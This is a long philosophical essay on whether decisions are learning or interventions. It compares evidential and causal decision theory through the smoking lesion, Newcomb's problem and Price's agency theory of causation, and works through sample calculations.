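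Ismael adds that the observer who can work everything out in advance is partly a fiction. According to relativity, no signal travels faster than light. Even an agent who knew every detail of the events that could have affected her so far could not work out her future, because it also depends on events elsewhere whose effects have not yet had time to reach her.

### The passenger and the steering wheel

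The 2018 essay *Decisions are not about changing the world* gives the strongest form of the learning account. It begins by claiming that physics leaves no room for a magical ability to change the world just by deciding. On this view, people are automatons, perhaps partly random ones, and what they call choosing is learning which possible world is actual. The essay compares a person to a passenger in an invisible car who watches new landscapes appear and keeps updating a map of what to expect. The passenger experiences good guesses about the road as choices, and feels as if she were driving. But her steering wheel isn't attached to the wheels, and her decisions are "nothing but updates".

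This is attractive because it keeps impossible worlds out of the calculation. Suppose two people in separate rooms, who reason in exactly the same way, must each cooperate or defect. They get 1,000,000 dollars each if both cooperate and 1,000 each if both defect. A person who defects while the other cooperates gets 1,001,000. If the two cannot reason differently, there is no world in which either gets 1,001,000. The essay lists only the two worlds in which they choose alike, and the one in which they cooperate is better.

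A commenter objected that the simile works against the essay, because real steering wheels do steer. People decide and act all the time, and so do some machines. After a crash, investigators want to know what a driverless car saw and decided, and nobody objects that the car can't have decided anything because it obeys the laws of physics. The essay's author replied that physics contains no "top-down causation", and that an agent seems less like an agent the more we know about it.

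This reply does not show that deciding is like being a passenger in a car. A physicist who says that a gas heated up because a piston compressed it need not suppose that the piston acted on the molecules from outside physics. Likewise, saying that the window opened because the machine gave that option a score of 7 adds nothing to the account of its circuits. Removing the passenger or covering her eyes would not change where the car arrives, but removing step 3 from the machine's program would keep the window shut.

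One can learn what will happen by watching, which doesn't affect the outcome, or by deliberating, which helps produce it. The window machine ends its run with a record of what it is about to do. This can be called an update, but the calculation that produced the record also started the motor. Someone can therefore accept that deciding is learning which world is actual and still hold that her deliberation affects what happens.

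Commenters on Yudkowsky's post had a similar argument. One compared people to a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is really on autoplay. Another answered that nothing the child does affects the character on the screen, whereas a person's brain activity nearly always causes what her body does.

Hieronymi brings out a further difference between deciding and watching the road. She thinks we have a default entitlement to rely on our own agency, so that until something shows us to be wrong, we can go directly from reasons for doing something to a view of the future in which we do it. A passenger has no such entitlement about where the car is going. Hieronymi here disagrees with some philosophers, who think that a person's view of what she will do must rest partly on evidence that she reliably does what she sees reason to do.

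One could still defend the passenger view by arguing that conscious deliberation perhaps only invents reasons after people have made up their minds in some other way. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought this may be true of much verbal reasoning, but they distinguished such reasoning from the brain processes that select an action. How much conscious reasoning contributes is a question for psychology. Determinism doesn't settle it, because a deterministic brain could deliberate and then act on the result, or it could act first and explain the action later.

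### Is effort pointless if the outcome is fixed?

The passenger simile encourages an old line of thought, fatalism. The fatalist reasons that in ten minutes the window will be either open or shut. If it will be open, deliberating now is unnecessary, and if it will be shut, deliberating is useless, so there is no point in deliberating. In a review of *Good and Real*, Clark observes that when people hear that they are natural, caused creatures, they often take the speaker to be leaning toward fatalism.

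One can test the inference on machines. Suppose hot and cold days are equally common. On hot days, opening the window scores 7 and leaving it shut scores 3. On cold days, the scores are reversed. All three machines below are deterministic, and the second machine's program stops as soon as it reaches the fatalist's conclusion.

| Machine | Hot day | Cold day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its model for both options | 7 | 7 | 7 |
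| Concludes that deliberation is pointless and leaves the window shut | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Always opens the window | 7 | 3 | 5 |

On a hot day the first machine's window was always going to be open, but only because the machine was going to run its model. The fatalist wrongly infers from "the window will be open" that "the window would be open whether or not I deliberated". One of Yudkowsky's commenters compared this to thinking that the wrong program is as good as the right one because either will produce some output.

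Another commenter saw a slight contradiction in telling people that their decisions are already determined and also asking them to decide carefully. The two are compatible because advice is one of the things that determine what people decide, and someone who hears it may think for longer and choose better. Even the 2018 essay allows for this when it says that the two identical reasoners would probably be smart enough to cooperate, at least after reading the essay.

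The essay's answer to why anyone should bother with decisions is that people are compelled to behave as if they were making them. It quotes Ambrose Bierce's officer, who tells a philosopher, "We hang because we must." This explains why people will keep deliberating, but the table gives a better reason to do so. Fatalism is reasonable only about things that don't depend on what one decides, such as whether the sun will come up tomorrow, or where the car will go if one really is a passenger.

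### Does a list of worlds give advice?

The essay also claims that listing possible worlds, with their probabilities and values, solves decision problems more simply than EDT or CDT. One of its examples is the absent-minded driver. He comes first to intersection X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to intersection Y. At Y he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for a payoff of 1. He can't tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

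The essay lists three worlds, worth 0, 4 and 1, and says that we learn which one the driver lives in by observing his decision. It also says that a driver who follows CDT would exit at once and get 0, but not what he should do instead. The driver cannot simply decide to be in the best world, the one worth 4, because he would have to continue at X and exit at Y, and he cannot tell which is which. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues.

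To get any advice, one has to vary his policy. Suppose that at each intersection he continues with probability p. He exits at X with probability 1 − p, exits at Y with probability p(1 − p), and continues past both with probability p². His expected payoff is

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

| p | Chance of 0 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
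| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the best expected payoff is 4/3. The driver could get it by rolling a die at each intersection and exiting on a 1 or a 2. The same three worlds appear in every row, and only their probabilities change. To find the best row, one has to work out the results of each policy before choosing a policy, as the window machine does.

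Another of the essay's examples shows that the advice can depend on which worlds go on the list. A woman hears a rumour that termites have done 1,000,000 dollars' worth of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if and only if exactly one of these is the case:

- she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter
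- she has termites and will not pay on receiving it

Once the letter has arrived, only two worlds are left. In one she pays and loses 1,000 dollars, and in the other she refuses and loses 1,000,000. If she picks the better of the two, she will pay.

The essay instead compares people who would pay with people who would refuse, before anyone has received a letter. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, both kinds of people lose an average of 10,000 dollars to termites, since paying never removes any. But people who would pay also receive the letter whenever their house is sound, which costs them another 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 dollars on average, so refusing is better by this comparison.

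Both lists are accurate. The essay favors the one drawn up in advance, and the calculations support it if the woman is choosing a policy. But the claim that a decision is an update fits both lists equally well, because she learns which world she is in whether she pays or refuses. The essay says of another problem that its result is "just a calculation of expected utilities", which a believer in free will may take as a recommendation. The woman holding the letter needs a recommendation, and to get one she must first settle whether she is choosing a policy or a single act.

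## Is a decision an intervention on the world?

On the intervention account, one judges an option by working out what would follow if the agent took it, without asking what would have led her to take it. Medical researchers do much the same when they want to know whether a drug works. Causal graphs, one of their tools, give the intervention account a precise form.

### Cutting the arrows

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. A variable's direct causes are called its parents. The usual assumption, called the Causal Markov Condition, is that once we know the values of a variable's parents, only its effects give us further information about it. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, gives the example of sunscreen and ice cream, which sell well on the same days because hot weather increases demand for both.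 Among days with the same weather, sunscreen sales don't help us predict ice cream sales.

P(outcome | action) is the probability of the outcome given that we learn of the action. The causal model keeps its arrows into the action, so the action is also evidence about its own causes. P(outcome | do(action)), which uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, is the probability of the outcome if something sets the action from outside. To calculate it, we remove the arrows into the action, give the action its new value, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

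Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take substance Y get disease X less often than others. Perhaps Y does nothing, and people who worry about their health both take Y and exercise more. P(X | takes Y) would then be low because taking Y is a sign of exercise, which lowers the risk of X. But if researchers pay the people in a trial to take Y, taking it is a sign only of the payment, so P(X | do(takes Y)) is the ordinary rate of the disease.

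### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is a decision problem with the same structure. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Half the population has the lesion. Of those people, 90 per cent smoke and 99 per cent get cancer. Of the rest, 10 per cent smoke and 1 per cent get cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to an agent and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion, and she must decide whether to smoke.

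In a population of 10,000, the numbers are as follows.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 4,500 | 4,455 | 500 | 495 |
| No lesion | 500 | 5 | 4,500 | 45 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,460 | 5,000 | 540 |

So P(cancer | smoke) = 4,460/5,000 = 0.892, and P(cancer | refrain) = 540/5,000 = 0.108. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses these figures:

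Smoke: 1,000 + 0.108 × 1,000,000 = 109,000

Refrain: 0.892 × 1,000,000 = 892,000

The graph has an arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. To find P(cancer | do(smoke)), one deletes the arrow into smoking. The chance of having the lesion then stays at one half, whatever the agent does:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

P(cancer | do(refrain)) is also 0.5. If a government forced all 10,000 people to smoke, 5,000 would get cancer, and if it forced them all to refrain, 5,000 would still get cancer. The sums are now

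Smoke: 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 501,000

Refrain: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

and smoking is better by exactly the 1,000 that it is worth. This is the verdict of causal decision theory (CDT), and most people find it easier to accept than taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a lesion one either has or hasn't got looks like superstition.

The essay *Decisions are not about changing the world* treats such causal graphs as a distraction, since it makes no difference whether a lesion causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, or one of these causes the other. This is correct because smoking itself is harmless in all of these cases. But if smoking caused cancer directly, with no lesion, and 89.2 per cent of smokers and 10.8 per cent of non-smokers still got it, there would be no arrow into smoking to delete. P(cancer | do(smoke)) would be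 0.892, and the agent should refrain. The frequencies of smoking and cancer are the same as in the lesion case, so on the intervention account the agent cannot work out what to do from a list of worlds and their probabilities alone.

### The tickle defence

Many evidential theorists also want their theory to recommend smoking in this problem, and the tickle defence is meant to show that it can. The defence assumes that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the "tickle". An agent can feel whether she has the craving before she decides, and once she has taken it into account, she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking.

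In the simplest case, everyone with the lesion has the craving and nobody else does. An agent who feels the craving knows that she has the lesion, and her chance of cancer is 0.99 whether she smokes or not. Under EDT, the expected value of smoking is 11,000 and that of refraining is 10,000. If she feels no craving, the values are 991,000 and 990,000. Even if the craving is an imperfect sign, smoking is better by 1,000 as long as her credence that she has the lesion is the same whichever option she supposes.

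So the defence works only if the craving accounts for the whole correlation between the lesion and smoking. It fails if the agent can't tell how strong her craving is, or if the lesion affects her choice in some other way, perhaps by weakening her willpower or making bad arguments for smoking seem good. As Stern notes, evidential theorists still have a reason not to smoke if the correlation persists given everything the agent knows.

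The correlation that remains need not be large. Let Δ be the difference between her credence that she has the lesion if she smokes and her credence that she has it if she refrains, given all that she knows about herself. Having the lesion raises the chance of cancer by 0.98, so for EDT the advantage of smoking is

1,000 − 980,000 × Δ

This is negative when Δ exceeds about 0.001. According to EDT, an agent who knows herself very well should still refrain from smoking if she thinks it would make the lesion even a fifth of a percentage point more likely. The tickle defence is therefore plausible as an account of what ideally self-aware agents would do, but fragile as a defence of EDT for everyone else.

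### One rule for both sides

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour and his student Christopher Meek argue that much of the debate between the two camps is misplaced. They propose to end it by distinguishing conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about.

One can draw the distinction by adding a node to the graph for the agent's intervention, with an arrow from it to smoking. No arrow runs from the lesion to this node, so learning that an agent has *intervened* to smoke is no evidence that she has the lesion. If she conditions on her intervention, EDT's formula gives 501,000 for smoking and 500,000 for refraining, so it favors smoking, as CDT does. If she thinks the lesion will influence whether she smokes, as it usually does in people, the formula gives 109,000 for smoking and 892,000 for refraining. Both sides can therefore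 use EDT's formula, and they disagree about what kind of event a decision is. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, observes that Glymour and Meek take no stand on this question. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, supports the formal side of the idea by arguing that we can regard the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain sort.

An agent could also be unsure whether she is intervening. Suppose her credence that she is intervening is c, whichever option she takes, and she averages the two sets of figures by that credence. Smoking is then better only if 1,000 × c is more than 783,000 × (1 − c), which requires c to be above 783/784, or about 99.87 per cent. If this way of averaging is right, a slight suspicion that the lesion is influencing her decision is enough to make her refrain.

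Schwarz uses an observation of Stern's to argue that conditioning on interventions doesn't always give CDT's verdict. With a few details added, his example runs as follows:

1. An agent is certain that smoking does not cause cancer and that her choice is an intervention, but she doesn't know the objective chances. She gives credence 0.5 to each of two hypotheses.
2. On one hypothesis, the chance that she intervenes to smoke is 0.9 and the chance that she gets cancer is also 0.9. On the other, both chances are 0.1. On each hypothesis, the two events are independent.
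3. If she supposes that she intervenes to smoke, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9. Her credence that she will get cancer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
4. If she supposes that she intervenes to refrain, her credence that she will get cancer falls to 0.18.

With the values used above, smoking comes to 181,000 and refraining to 820,000. She would refrain because of a correlation that exists only in her uncertainty. Stern's remedy is to calculate the value of each option under each hypothesis, then weight the results by her current credence in that hypothesis. That again gives 501,000 for smoking and 500,000 for refraining.

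But this is essentially David Lewis's formula for CDT, with causal graphs in place of his hypotheses. So the two sides seem to disagree both about whether decisions are interventions and about whether an agent should treat her choice as evidence about which causal hypothesis is true. Schwarz goes further and argues that Lewis's formula gives CDT's verdicts by itself, so decision theorists don't need interventions.

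### News from the future

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Glymour and Meek's proposal to what he calls "exotic" situations, such as those involving crystal balls or time travellers. Stern illustrates Hitchcock's approach with a world in which smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells a woman who would enjoy smoking that her lungs will blacken. Different versions of CDT disagree about whether she should smoke. On Hitchcock's approach, she considers intervening to smoke and intervening to refrain, and takes the oracle's news as given in both cases. Her lungs will be black either way, so she has no cancer-related reason to refrain, which seems right.

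An example that Stern takes from Nevin Climenhaga is a problem for this approach. A woman knows that a burglar will choose one of the 1,000 houses in her neighbourhood at random, break down the door if it is still standing, and steal everything he can. An infallible crystal ball shows her that her front door will be down tomorrow morning. She could kick it down herself, which would hurt her foot a little. If she doesn't, the burglar is the likely explanation for the fallen door, but if she does, her kick explains it and the chance that he burgles her house is back to 1 in 1,000. Conditioning on her intervention therefore favours kicking the door down, although the kick has no effect on which house the burglar picks.

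To avoid this, Stern proposes that the agent treat the news as an intervention too. The agent supposes that something has set the door to "down" independently of both her and the burglar. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whatever she does, so she can spare her foot.

The proposal gives the verdict that defenders of CDT want, but it requires the agent to suppose, while she deliberates, that the door will be down for some independent reason. The crystal ball showed her only that the door will be down, and Stern accepts that it would be irrational for her to believe the rest. The justification is a stronger version of Joyce's evidential autonomy, on which a deliberating agent has to treat her choice as irrelevant to anything she already has evidence about. Stern concedes that this may be the start of a new argument against CDT, since Bayesians normally require people to condition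 on what they have actually learned.

### Decisions have causes

From a third-person point of view, a decision has causes like any other event, and the lesion may be one of those causes. So it seems wrong for the agent to use a graph that omits the arrow from the lesion to her smoking.

An intervention, in the technical sense, can have causes, as long as they are independent of the other causes in the graph. If a woman lets a coin decide whether she smokes, the way she throws it may fully determine how it lands, but smoking because of the coin is still no evidence of the lesion. The causes of her decision matter only if they are connected with the things she cares about, so determinism is not a problem by itself.

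In the smoking lesion, though, they usually are connected. Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent's disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor's occasional mistakes come only from imperfect evidence about that disposition. Nothing outside the graph can then intervene on her choice. The same is true if the predictor is perfect, because an independent cause of her choice would sometimes make it differ from the forecast. She still seems to have a choice to make, as would a robot in her position.

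The technical notion of an intervention can also apply when nobody makes a choice. If random electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles sometimes make her reach for one box, they count as interventions, although she has no control over them. Schwarz concludes that being a genuine choice is different from being an intervention. In a later post, Schwarz adds that a Newcomb agent's decision can hardly be an independent cause in the graph, since she should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides.

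Defenders of the intervention account can reply that it describes how an agent should evaluate her options, not where her decision comes from. Stern states an argument open to them, that agents must represent their choices as causally autonomous even when they are not. We often seem to represent choices this way without noticing. *The Mystery of Agency*, by Schwarz, describes Jack, who needs to get to town and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine and driver for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody concludes that he should hire it because he would then be rich. We imagine him in the limousine with his actual bank balance and work out what would happen next. We can do this without thinking that such a choice would have no cause.

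So the reply answers the objection that the intervention account contradicts science. But supposing that a choice has no cause can conflict with what an agent believes. In another of Schwarz's examples, Jocasta is confident that the world obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and she wants to tell the truth, so she should obviously say yes. To evaluate saying no, she has to imagine the actual past followed by a different answer. Her laws would be false in that world, so "no" would also be true, and she can't explain why "yes" is the better answer. She could instead keep the laws fixed and imagine a different past, but the same problem then arises if the question is about a past event that would have been different.

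The reply also doesn't show that agents *should* evaluate their options in this way. An evidential theorist can agree that Jack shouldn't hire the limousine, because Jack knows his bank balance and hiring one would give him no reason to think he is rich. The smoker who has no craving to go by doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and deleting the arrow ignores something she knows about how people come to smoke. Defenders of CDT rightly say that she can't do anything about the lesion, but they disagree with evidential theorists about whether evidence about things one can't affect should count.

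### What does the agent set?

Schwarz argues against the obvious view that a decision, if it is an intervention, intervenes on the bodily act, such as lighting a cigarette. The argument uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about a physician called Jill. Drug A would relieve her patient's minor skin condition without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and she can't find out which is which. Given what she knows, she should give him drug A.

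Now suppose someone has secretly put drug C in the packaging of drug A. Jill can no longer give drug A, so it is odd to say that she ought to. At most she ought to give the drug in that packaging. But the package might be empty, or she might be about to have a seizure that prevents her from opening it. If her options have to be things she is certain she can do, she is left with something like *trying* to open the package.

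Her options can't include everything she is able to do, either. She is able to cure the patient, because she can give him the drug that happens to be the cure. If "cure the patient" were an option, it would be the best one, but she doesn't know which drug is the cure. So Schwarz adds a requirement, which he calls transparency, that the agent must be able to become certain she is taking an option just by deciding to take it.

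Ordinary acts do not meet this requirement. Schwarz uses "willing" for whatever does meet it, and says that other authors speak of trying, intending or deciding. This is close to Mullen's definition of options as decisions that the agent is certain she can make. But it is hard to be certain even of this. A demon might be watching Jill's brain, ready to stop her if it sees a particular decision coming. Some philosophers also think that a person with a severe phobia of spiders cannot even will to touch one, and people may not know that they have the phobia.

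Schwarz explains where the idea of willings might come from by asking how one would design a robot. Activating its red wire normally raises its left arm, but if the robot is standing beside a wall, the arm presses against the wall instead. An engineer therefore shouldn't let it choose among acts such as "raise the left arm", since it may not know whether it can do them. A better design is the following:

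- The robot chooses among motor commands, X₁, X₂ and so on. Choosing X₂ activates the red wire.
- Its database records what each command is likely to lead to in different circumstances. It can learn this by trial and error.
- The commands have no other meaning for the robot. It doesn't need to know that it has a red wire.
- It always treats every command as available, and becomes certain that it has chosen X₂ simply by choosing it.
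- The database contains nothing about what causes a command.

The last point is deliberate. If the robot believed that choosing X₂ would mean that the past had been different, it might choose X₂ because it preferred that past. The engineer doesn't want this, since the robot can't influence the past. The robot's commands would seem to it to enter the world from outside, while the engineer would see that its processor had sent a current down a wire, for reasons that one could trace through its circuits.

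Schwarz suspects that people evolved to work roughly this way. If so, willings are useful fictions. No event in the brain is both uncaused and certain to be available, but an agent that represents its options as having both features can choose well without knowing any physiology. He doubts there is a workable alternative, and suggests that perhaps the best we can do is deliberate as if the fiction were true.

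This is a good explanation of why agents would leave the causes of their choices out of their models. It supports CDT less than it might seem to, because how well the design works depends on the environment. Suppose the engineer knows that the robot will face Newcomb's problem and that the predictor will inspect the robot's program beforehand. If she wants the robot to come back with a million dollars, she should give it a program that takes one box.

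In deciding, an agent could be intervening on her program rather than on her act. The online essay *Decision theory* contrasts two ways an agent could model its own choice. The first model has a node called "My action", which the agent sets by surgery while the rest stays the same. An agent that uses this model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The second model also includes the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and its actions.

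Treating a decision as an intervention doesn't settle Newcomb's problem until one says which node the decision sets. If the predictor bases his forecast on the innards, they have an arrow to the forecast as well as to the act. Setting them to "one box" therefore makes a full box 99 per cent likely, and the values are 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, just as they are for EDT. The calculation is still causal, because it sets the innards rather than conditioning on the act. A causal theorist will answer that a person standing in front of the boxes can't set the state his brain was in when the predictor examined it yesterday. In the smoking lesion the choice of node makes less difference, because the willing, the movement of the hand and the smoking all come after the lesion, and none of them affects cancer.

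### Two full boxes

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes makes the difference between an act and a policy clearer. The predictor put a million dollars in the second box if and only if she forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the thousand dollars behind. If the agent sees that both boxes are full, should the agent leave the thousand?

If she is evaluating her act, EDT and CDT both tell her to take it. Intervening on the act leaves the million where it is. Conditioning on the act also makes no difference to the million, because she can see it, and her credence that it is there is 1 whichever option she supposes. She gets 1,001,000 for taking both and 1,000,000 for taking one. (If the predictor is perfect, EDT can't even do the sum. Seeing two full boxes and taking both then has probability 0, and one can't divide by zero.)

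The result is different if the agent compares policies using only what she knew before she looked. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and she takes the thousand whenever the million is missing.

| Policy on seeing two full boxes | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990,010 |
| Take both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |

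The million is usually there for people who would leave the thousand and missing for those who would take both. *Decisions are not about changing the world* concludes that making the boxes transparent adds nothing to the original problem. It grants that taking both would make sense for someone who sees two full boxes, but answers that people who would do this almost never see two full boxes.

That is true of the policies, but by now the agent is already in that world. On the learning account, she finds out what she does by deciding. If she takes both boxes, she learns that she has the policy in the bottom row. Before she looked, this would have been bad news, because it meant a 99 per cent chance of missing the million. Now it only means that she is one of the few people the predictor got wrong, and she gets an extra thousand dollars. So the learning account doesn't give her a reason to leave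 the thousand either, unless she evaluates her policy as though she had not yet seen what is in the boxes.

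## Does causation itself depend on the standpoint of a deciding agent?

An agent must already know which way the arrows in her causal graph run before she can delete the arrow into smoking. The intervention account therefore takes causation as given and uses it to explain how to decide. Some philosophers instead think that people distinguish causes from effects because they make decisions, and that a creature that could only watch the world would have no use for the distinction.

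### Russell's problem

In 1912 Bertrand Russell complained that the law of causation had survived, like the monarchy, "only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm". According to Price's *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, a lecture for the centenary of Russell's paper, Russell was bothered that advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy never mentioned causes, and that nothing in fundamental physics seemed to distinguish the past from the future in the way causes differ from effects. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, adds that fundamental laws relate whole states of the world, not single events. When one billiard ball hits another, the second ball's motion also depends on no other ball hitting it.

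Nancy Cartwright answered that people need causes to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Her example is a letter from an insurance company. Buying life insurance would not help someone live longer, even if the company's customers lived longer than average. Hartry Field thinks that reconciling her point with Russell's is probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. According to Price, Ramsey had the beginnings of a solution in 1929.

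### The only ultimate contingency

In *General Propositions and Causality*, Ramsey asked what people believe about the future that they don't believe about the past. People think the past is settled, though present events can still be evidence about it, as when a neighbour sees an open window and infers that the room was hot. Ramsey's answer, in a passage Price quotes, is that a person's own present choice is irrelevant *for her* to any past event. The neighbour can treat her choice as a sign of the past, and so can she later, but while she is choosing, it affects only the probabilities she gives to the future. "In a sense", Ramsey wrote, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency." *Epilogue*, an essay on Ramsey's pragmatism, notes that he regarded this kind of work as a psychological analysis of causal judgement, not a metaphysics of causation.

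Price develops the remark into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A deliberating agent cannot take herself to have evidence about which option she will choose.
2. The causes of her choice would be such evidence, and so would anything else she could know beforehand that is correlated with it. So she has to treat her choice as probabilistically independent of all these things.
3. Some other things still become more or less probable when she supposes that she takes one option and not another.
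4. Those are the things she calls the effects of her choice.

Price supports step 1 by pointing out that it is odd to say "I know I'll vote for Obama, but I'm still making up my mind", and extends the point from knowledge to credence. The extended point is close to the disputed thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, which Liu and Price themselves accept only for some notions of credence. Hieronymi's example of a prospective parent who is confident that she will adopt but still has to decide is a problem for this thesis. But the argument may not need a claim this strong. If an agent's authority over her own decisions, to which Price has also appealed, entitles her to set the evidence aside, the argument can proceed to steps 2 to 4.

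A barometer shows how this could give causation a direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the air pressure in a sealed room is low half the time, and that the barometer reads low on 90 per cent of those occasions and on 10 per cent of the others. Someone who only watches will find that a low reading is 90 per cent likely given low pressure, and that low pressure is 90 per cent likely given a low reading. The two figures are equal, so they can't show which is the cause. An agent, however, can pump air out of the room or push the needle down with her finger.

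| What she supposes | Chance of the other, if she only watches | Chance of the other, if she decides to bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure is low | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The barometer reads low | 0.9 | 0.5 |

She could have checked the pressure with another instrument before pushing the needle, so she has to treat her push as independent of the pressure, and the chance that the pressure is low stays at one half. She could not have checked in advance what the barometer would read after she used the pump, and she knows from experience that the reading usually follows the pressure. So the pressure is the cause and the reading is the effect. The do-operator also gives 0.5, but using it requires a graph that already has an arrow from the pressure to the barometer, and Price wants to explain what people mean by that arrow.

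The same approach might explain counterfactuals. While deciding, the agent needs only conditionals about something she can make true, such as "If I pump, the needle will fall". The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that people then extend this reasoning to choices they only imagine facing, with counterfactuals as a by-product.

### Why do causes come first?

So far nothing explains why effects come later than their causes. Ramsey said only that people naturally trace the consequences of their actions forward in time. Price argues that human plans are all directed towards the future because people deliberate before they act. He compares plans to turtles that hatch on an east-facing beach and all head east because there is no other way to leave it. Russell had attributed the difference between past and future to memory, which works only backwards, but Price attributes it to deliberation.

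This makes the direction of causation depend on a contingent fact about people. Price thinks there could be agents in some remote part of the universe where entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases towards what we call the past. They would deliberate in that direction and take what we call effects to be causes. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, holds that there is no objective sense in which we would be right and they would be wrong.

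Ramsey also gave no reason why the *whole* past should be independent of a present choice. Suppose a woman has a ticket for yesterday's lottery and has not heard the result. Why is it useless for her to try now to ensure that she won? Price thinks the philosopher Michael Dummett found the right condition, which is that one can coherently think of oneself as affecting a past event as long as one doesn't think one could have found out about it before acting. The woman could have looked up the result, so she has to treat it as fixed. Dummett was interested in whether people can pray for something to have happened. Price thinks the exception for past events that one couldn't have found out about may matter in quantum mechanics, though he admits that few people agree.

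### Is causation like colour?

In 1993 Price and Peter Menzies proposed that the concept of causation is related to our experience as agents in the way that the concept of colour is related to our experience as observers. On one familiar theory of colour, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. This theory doesn't imply that sunsets were colourless before anything could see them, because people who talk about ancient sunsets apply the colour concepts they have now. Likewise, the proposal about causation doesn't imply that nothing caused anything before there were agents.

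Price has since compared "cause" to the word "foreigner". We apply "foreigner" to people across a border, they apply it to us, and both uses are correct. Foreigners are real, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking. Creatures that had never lived in tribes would have no use for the word, just as creatures that could not act would have no use for "cause".

Price also uses an everyday example from the philosopher James Woodward. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but nobody says the stranger caused the death, because nobody considers the visit a serious possibility. Price takes this to show that speakers can differ over causes because they differ over what they treat as open to choice. The example shows that people's interests affect which causes they mention, but it only weakly supports the claim about direction, which still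 depends mainly on the example of the time-reversed agents.

### Does the explanation go in a circle?

Acting means bringing something about, which is already a causal notion. Menzies and Price replied that people can learn this notion from examples. A child can learn what it is to bring something about by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as she can learn what "looks red" means from samples of red things.

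Price's own preferred answer is to give up the attempt to define causation and ask instead how creatures like us came to talk about it. Our ancestors had to *be* agents for this to happen, but did not have to think of themselves as agents. A theorist can therefore use causal terms to describe what they did without assuming that they already had causal concepts.

This reply seems to work for the history of the concept, but it leaves open what a world must contain for it to have causes. Price grants that an agency theory could not answer that question without circularity. He compares such an answer to saying that bricks have to be made from a special kind of brick. But he thinks questions about human thought and language are more useful here. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) criticizes the theory even as an account of how people talk, arguing that the link with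 agency cannot account for all the conditions under which people make causal claims.

### Earthquakes

Nobody can move a continental plate, but movements of the plates cause earthquakes. Menzies and Price say that people extend the concept of causation to such cases by analogy, because the plates share non-causal features with situations that people can manipulate. Woodward objects that a seismologist's small model can look very like the real plates and still leave out processes that matter only on a large scale. A good model is one in which the *same causal processes* operate. If so, the analogy depends on the concept of causation it was supposed to extend.

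Price replies that Woodward has to take the same step, since Woodward too believes there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene. An agency theorist can use whatever principles Woodward uses to take it. This is a fair defense of Price's current view, which no longer tries to reduce causation to anything else. It helps the 1993 theory less, because that theory aimed at a reduction, whereas Woodward never promised one and can say openly that the resemblance is causal.

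Price adds that the extension is always provisional. He imagines a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes. Clocks sent through one run in the opposite direction in time to clocks sent through the other. Which events in the region we could use to manipulate others would depend on which wormhole we entered through, so there would be no clear answer about which events were the causes.

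### Does it matter that an agent does it?

Woodward's main objection is that a human action is one event among others. We can learn what causes what from it only if it has the right causal features, and an event that involves no human being could have them too. In his example, an experimenter freely decides which patients will take a drug, and those who take it recover more often, but only because of a placebo effect. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery even though the experimenter chose freely and the drug itself does nothing. The experimenter needs an intervention in the technical sense, which changes recovery, if at all, only through the drug.

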